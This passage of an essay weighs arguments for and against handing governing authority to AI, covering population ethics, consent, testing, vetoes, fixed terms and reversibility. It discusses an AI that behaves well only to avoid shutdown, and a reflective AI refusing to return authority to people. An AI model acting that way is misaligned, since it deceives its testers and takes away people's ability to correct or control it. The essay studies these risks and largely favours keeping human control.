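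Bentham's Bulldog also worries about handing control to the wrong kind of AI. If a society in 1700 had given control to a machine that faithfully preserved its values, slavery might have become permanent. People today probably make serious moral mistakes too, perhaps in how they treat animals, and an AI that kept to today's values could preserve those mistakes. The post therefore recommends AI systems that examine moral arguments and change their aims when they find good reasons to.

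Some of these arguments are about abstract questions with large practical consequences, such as how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose an AI must choose between a world of 100 people with a welfare of 10 each and a world of 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and that the threshold is 2. The larger world is better under totalism because its total welfare is 10,000 rather than 1,000, but the smaller world is better under the critical-level theory because every life in the larger one is below the threshold.

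| | 100 people at 10 | 10,000 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Critical level of 2 | 800 | −10,000 |

The larger world is ten times better according to totalism and a disaster according to the other theory. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are unlikely to settle such questions, and would probably ignore the answer if an AI found it. If there is no correct answer, the AI should follow a compromise. For example, if half of humanity would accept totalism after careful reflection, it would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a future without any such guidance would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

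The argument relies heavily on these guesses, because they make almost any downside of a handover look small. The guesses also depend on an AI's ability to find the right answer, which would be very hard to check. The post suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems do philosophy better than the best humans. Philosophers could judge the quality of an argument, but they disagree about population ethics, and they might not be able to tell an AI that had discovered a surprising moral truth from one that had made a subtle mistake.

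The post sets other conditions. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI is not scheming. The AI should have stable preferences, be much more intelligent than people, and have a good record on less important work, such as running a company. It should also not want to lock in its current values.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks some handover is probably inevitable in the long run, since AI will become so much more capable than people. If so, it makes sense to ask which kind would be best. But believing that a handover is inevitable can help bring it about, because people who believe this have little reason to look for an alternative.

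### Self-government

Opponents of a handover can object even if they accept that AI would make better decisions. In the post Castro quotes, Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security is worth giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Most people would not want a wise foreign king to rule their country, even if he ran the hospitals well. Teslo adds that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how most of humanity would have consented to one.

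Bentham's Bulldog replies that on several plausible views, what matters is how good the decisions are, not who makes them. Few people object that children cannot vote, and few think the public should choose between cancer treatments. Citizens already hand most decisions to elected representatives.

In each of these examples, though, people keep a way to take back control. Children grow up and get the vote. The public does not choose cancer drugs, but it can vote out a government that runs the health service badly. Representatives have to stand for re-election. The examples are good evidence that self-government is compatible with a great deal of delegation, but they don't support delegation that nobody can end.

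A harder reply is that if some AI systems are conscious, as Bentham's Bulldog thinks future ones may be, people who keep all the power would be denying a say to beings who might greatly outnumber them. The post suggests that giving such minds political rights would be a natural extension of liberal principles, and would lead to a handover because they would have more votes. But companies can copy software. In a world of 8 billion people, a company that made 9 billion copies of one obedient system could outvote everyone. So even if AI systems deserve protection, giving every copy an equal vote might give power to whoever owned the most computers.

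In 2022 the philosopher Sven Nyholm observed that writers on AI risk tend to treat more human control as better, although complete control over another person is wrong. He argued that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what that wish symbolises. He found control over AI easier to defend where it amounts to a kind of self-control. Vacek replied in 2023 that people need only considerable control, not complete control. She added that considerable control over someone else is not always wrong, for instance where one person is responsible for what another does.

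Vacek's reply seems right for the systems that institutions use now. A hospital needs to be able to stop its bed software, but it does not need to dominate it in every respect. Nyholm's argument would be stronger if AI systems had interests of their own. Even then, it would be a reason not to own them rather than a reason to obey them, just as the rule against owning another adult does not require anyone to accept that adult as a permanent ruler.

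### What a test cannot show

Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI is benevolent enough to rule. The difficulty is partly statistical. If an AI makes 3 million decisions without a serious failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million decisions, provided that later decisions resemble the tested ones. A permanent handover breaks that condition, because people could still switch the system off during every test. An AI that behaves well because it cares about people could produce the same 3 million good decisions as one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down.

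Bentham's Bulldog suggests that testers could gather useful evidence by giving an AI real chances to misbehave when the stakes are high, or by studying its internal workings to find out what motivates it. Studying its internal workings might eventually reveal things that behavioural tests cannot. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But centuries of good behaviour under human authority would still be weak evidence of how an AI would behave after that authority had ended.

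An AI designed to revise its values through reflection is even harder to test, because the values that passed the test may not be the ones it holds a century later. But an AI whose values cannot change may preserve today's moral mistakes.

Power would be easier to take back from bad human rulers than from a much more capable AI. Human rulers need soldiers and officials, who may desert them, but people who had already handed power to such an AI could do little to make the AI return it. People who wait can also still hand over power later. These differences count against the view that keeping power in human hands is no safer than giving it to an AI that might hand it back. The case for that view is that human rulers are unpredictable too, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have often locked harmful institutions in place for a very long time.

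### If the AI never failed

If an AI always did exactly what it was set up to do, and everyone knew this, some objections to a permanent handover would disappear.

| Objection | With a perfectly reliable AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know how it will behave | Disappears |
| Nobody could correct a mistake | Disappears for the AI's own mistakes, but remains for mistakes in the goals people gave it |
| Its builders could make it serve themselves | Remains, and becomes more serious |
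| Most of humanity never agreed to it | Remains, and later generations could not agree even if everyone alive did |
| People should govern themselves | Remains |

Reliability makes the third objection more serious, because a perfectly obedient system would always do what its owner wanted. To address this, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that several companies' AI systems agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, while outside investigators watch for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to seize power, but the companies could still share an interest that the public does not.

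If the AI were also perfectly reliable about morality, it would choose good goals and refuse to serve a selfish owner, so only the objections about consent and self-government would remain. People who value democracy purely for its results would have no reason to refuse, and even those who value it for its own sake might accept if the alternative were terrible enough. People sometimes accept emergency rule in a war for the same reason, but emergency rule is supposed to end.

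### Some decisions, or a fixed term

Some positions fall between keeping every decision and giving them all away for good. Mowshowitz thinks the known alternatives to handing control to a superintelligence are worse or would soon fail, and that the only plan that avoids this choice is not to build one. His objection to the middle positions is weaker for the less capable systems that governments could use in the meantime.

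Humanity could hand over some domains and keep others. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is a version of this, but enough tasks can add up to governing. Suppose a tax office lets AI find undeclared income, then set penalties, then hear appeals, and finally draft next year's tax law for the minister. Each step is only a task, but together they leave people very little of the tax system to run, although nobody decided to hand it over. According to Castro, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

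Deciding where to set limits is difficult even for someone who wants them. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI building its own successors but, as The Straits Times notes, did not say where they should be. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

People could also let AI decide and keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. The comparison holds for ordinary decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and people veto 8 of the wrong ones along with 5% of the right ones. If a mistaken veto does as much harm as a wrong decision, the veto raises the total harm from the equivalent of 10 wrong decisions to about 52.

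The argument against a human veto is weaker for a few irreversible decisions, where a veto often only delays action. Suppose 20 decisions are irreversible, and one of them is wrong and would do 1,000 units of harm. If people can veto only those 20, they mistakenly block about one good decision, and the delay does 1 unit of harm. Even if they had only a 13.6% chance of catching the bad one, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the veto would prevent 136 units of harm on average.

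A legislature could also grant authority for a fixed term. An AI might plan a country's electricity supply for five years, after which its authority would lapse unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Lawmakers would have a real choice only if somebody else could take over the planning as soon as the term ended. AccComp's accountants lost their skills within seven years, so a 20-year term might be permanent in practice.

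### Planning to take authority back

Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handover be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This would preserve some of the value of being able to change course, which a permanent handover destroys. But reversal would work only if the AI gave up control and people were able to take over.

The post's own reasoning makes the first of these doubtful. It argues that people ignore inconvenient moral truths, and that the difference between human decisions and good ones could be worth galaxies of happy lives. A reflective AI that accepted this argument would have a strong reason to refuse when people asked for their authority back. The post recommends that developers train AI to worry about locking values in, which might help. It would be safer if people could take back authority without the AI's agreement, for example by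 keeping physical control of the computers it runs on.

People also have to remain competent. Suppose a government hands economic policy to an automated system for 20 years and starts with 200 officials who know how to make it. If 5% of those remaining leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 72 are left at the end, and none of them has made a real decision in two decades.

The government could have its officials review the AI's proposals, but this might only hide the decline in their skills. Officials who review a plan do not have to think of the options, choose between them under pressure or deal with the consequences. The first reviewers will have learned to judge difficult plans by making some themselves. Their successors will not have done so, although their reports may sound just as competent. If the AI performs well, no crisis will expose the problem and practice will seem unnecessary,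 so people are less likely to be ready for the end of a handover that has gone well.

People could stay ready to take back control by continuing to make some of the decisions. Suppose a health service makes 100,000 decisions a year and leaves 2,000 of them to people. If people are wrong 5% of the time and the AI 1%, this causes 80 extra mistakes a year. The argument about saving lives applies here too, because some patients would suffer to preserve an ability that the country might never use. As in the hospital's drill on paper, staff could instead decide the same cases as the AI without acting on their answers. That would protect patients, but staff would get no practice at making decisions with real consequences.

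A law could make the AI's authority lapse if officials fail a regular test of working without it. Lawmakers would then have a reason to fund the practice officials need to pass. But the authority would lapse just when officials had shown they could not take over, so the tests would have to come several years before the lapse to leave time for retraining.
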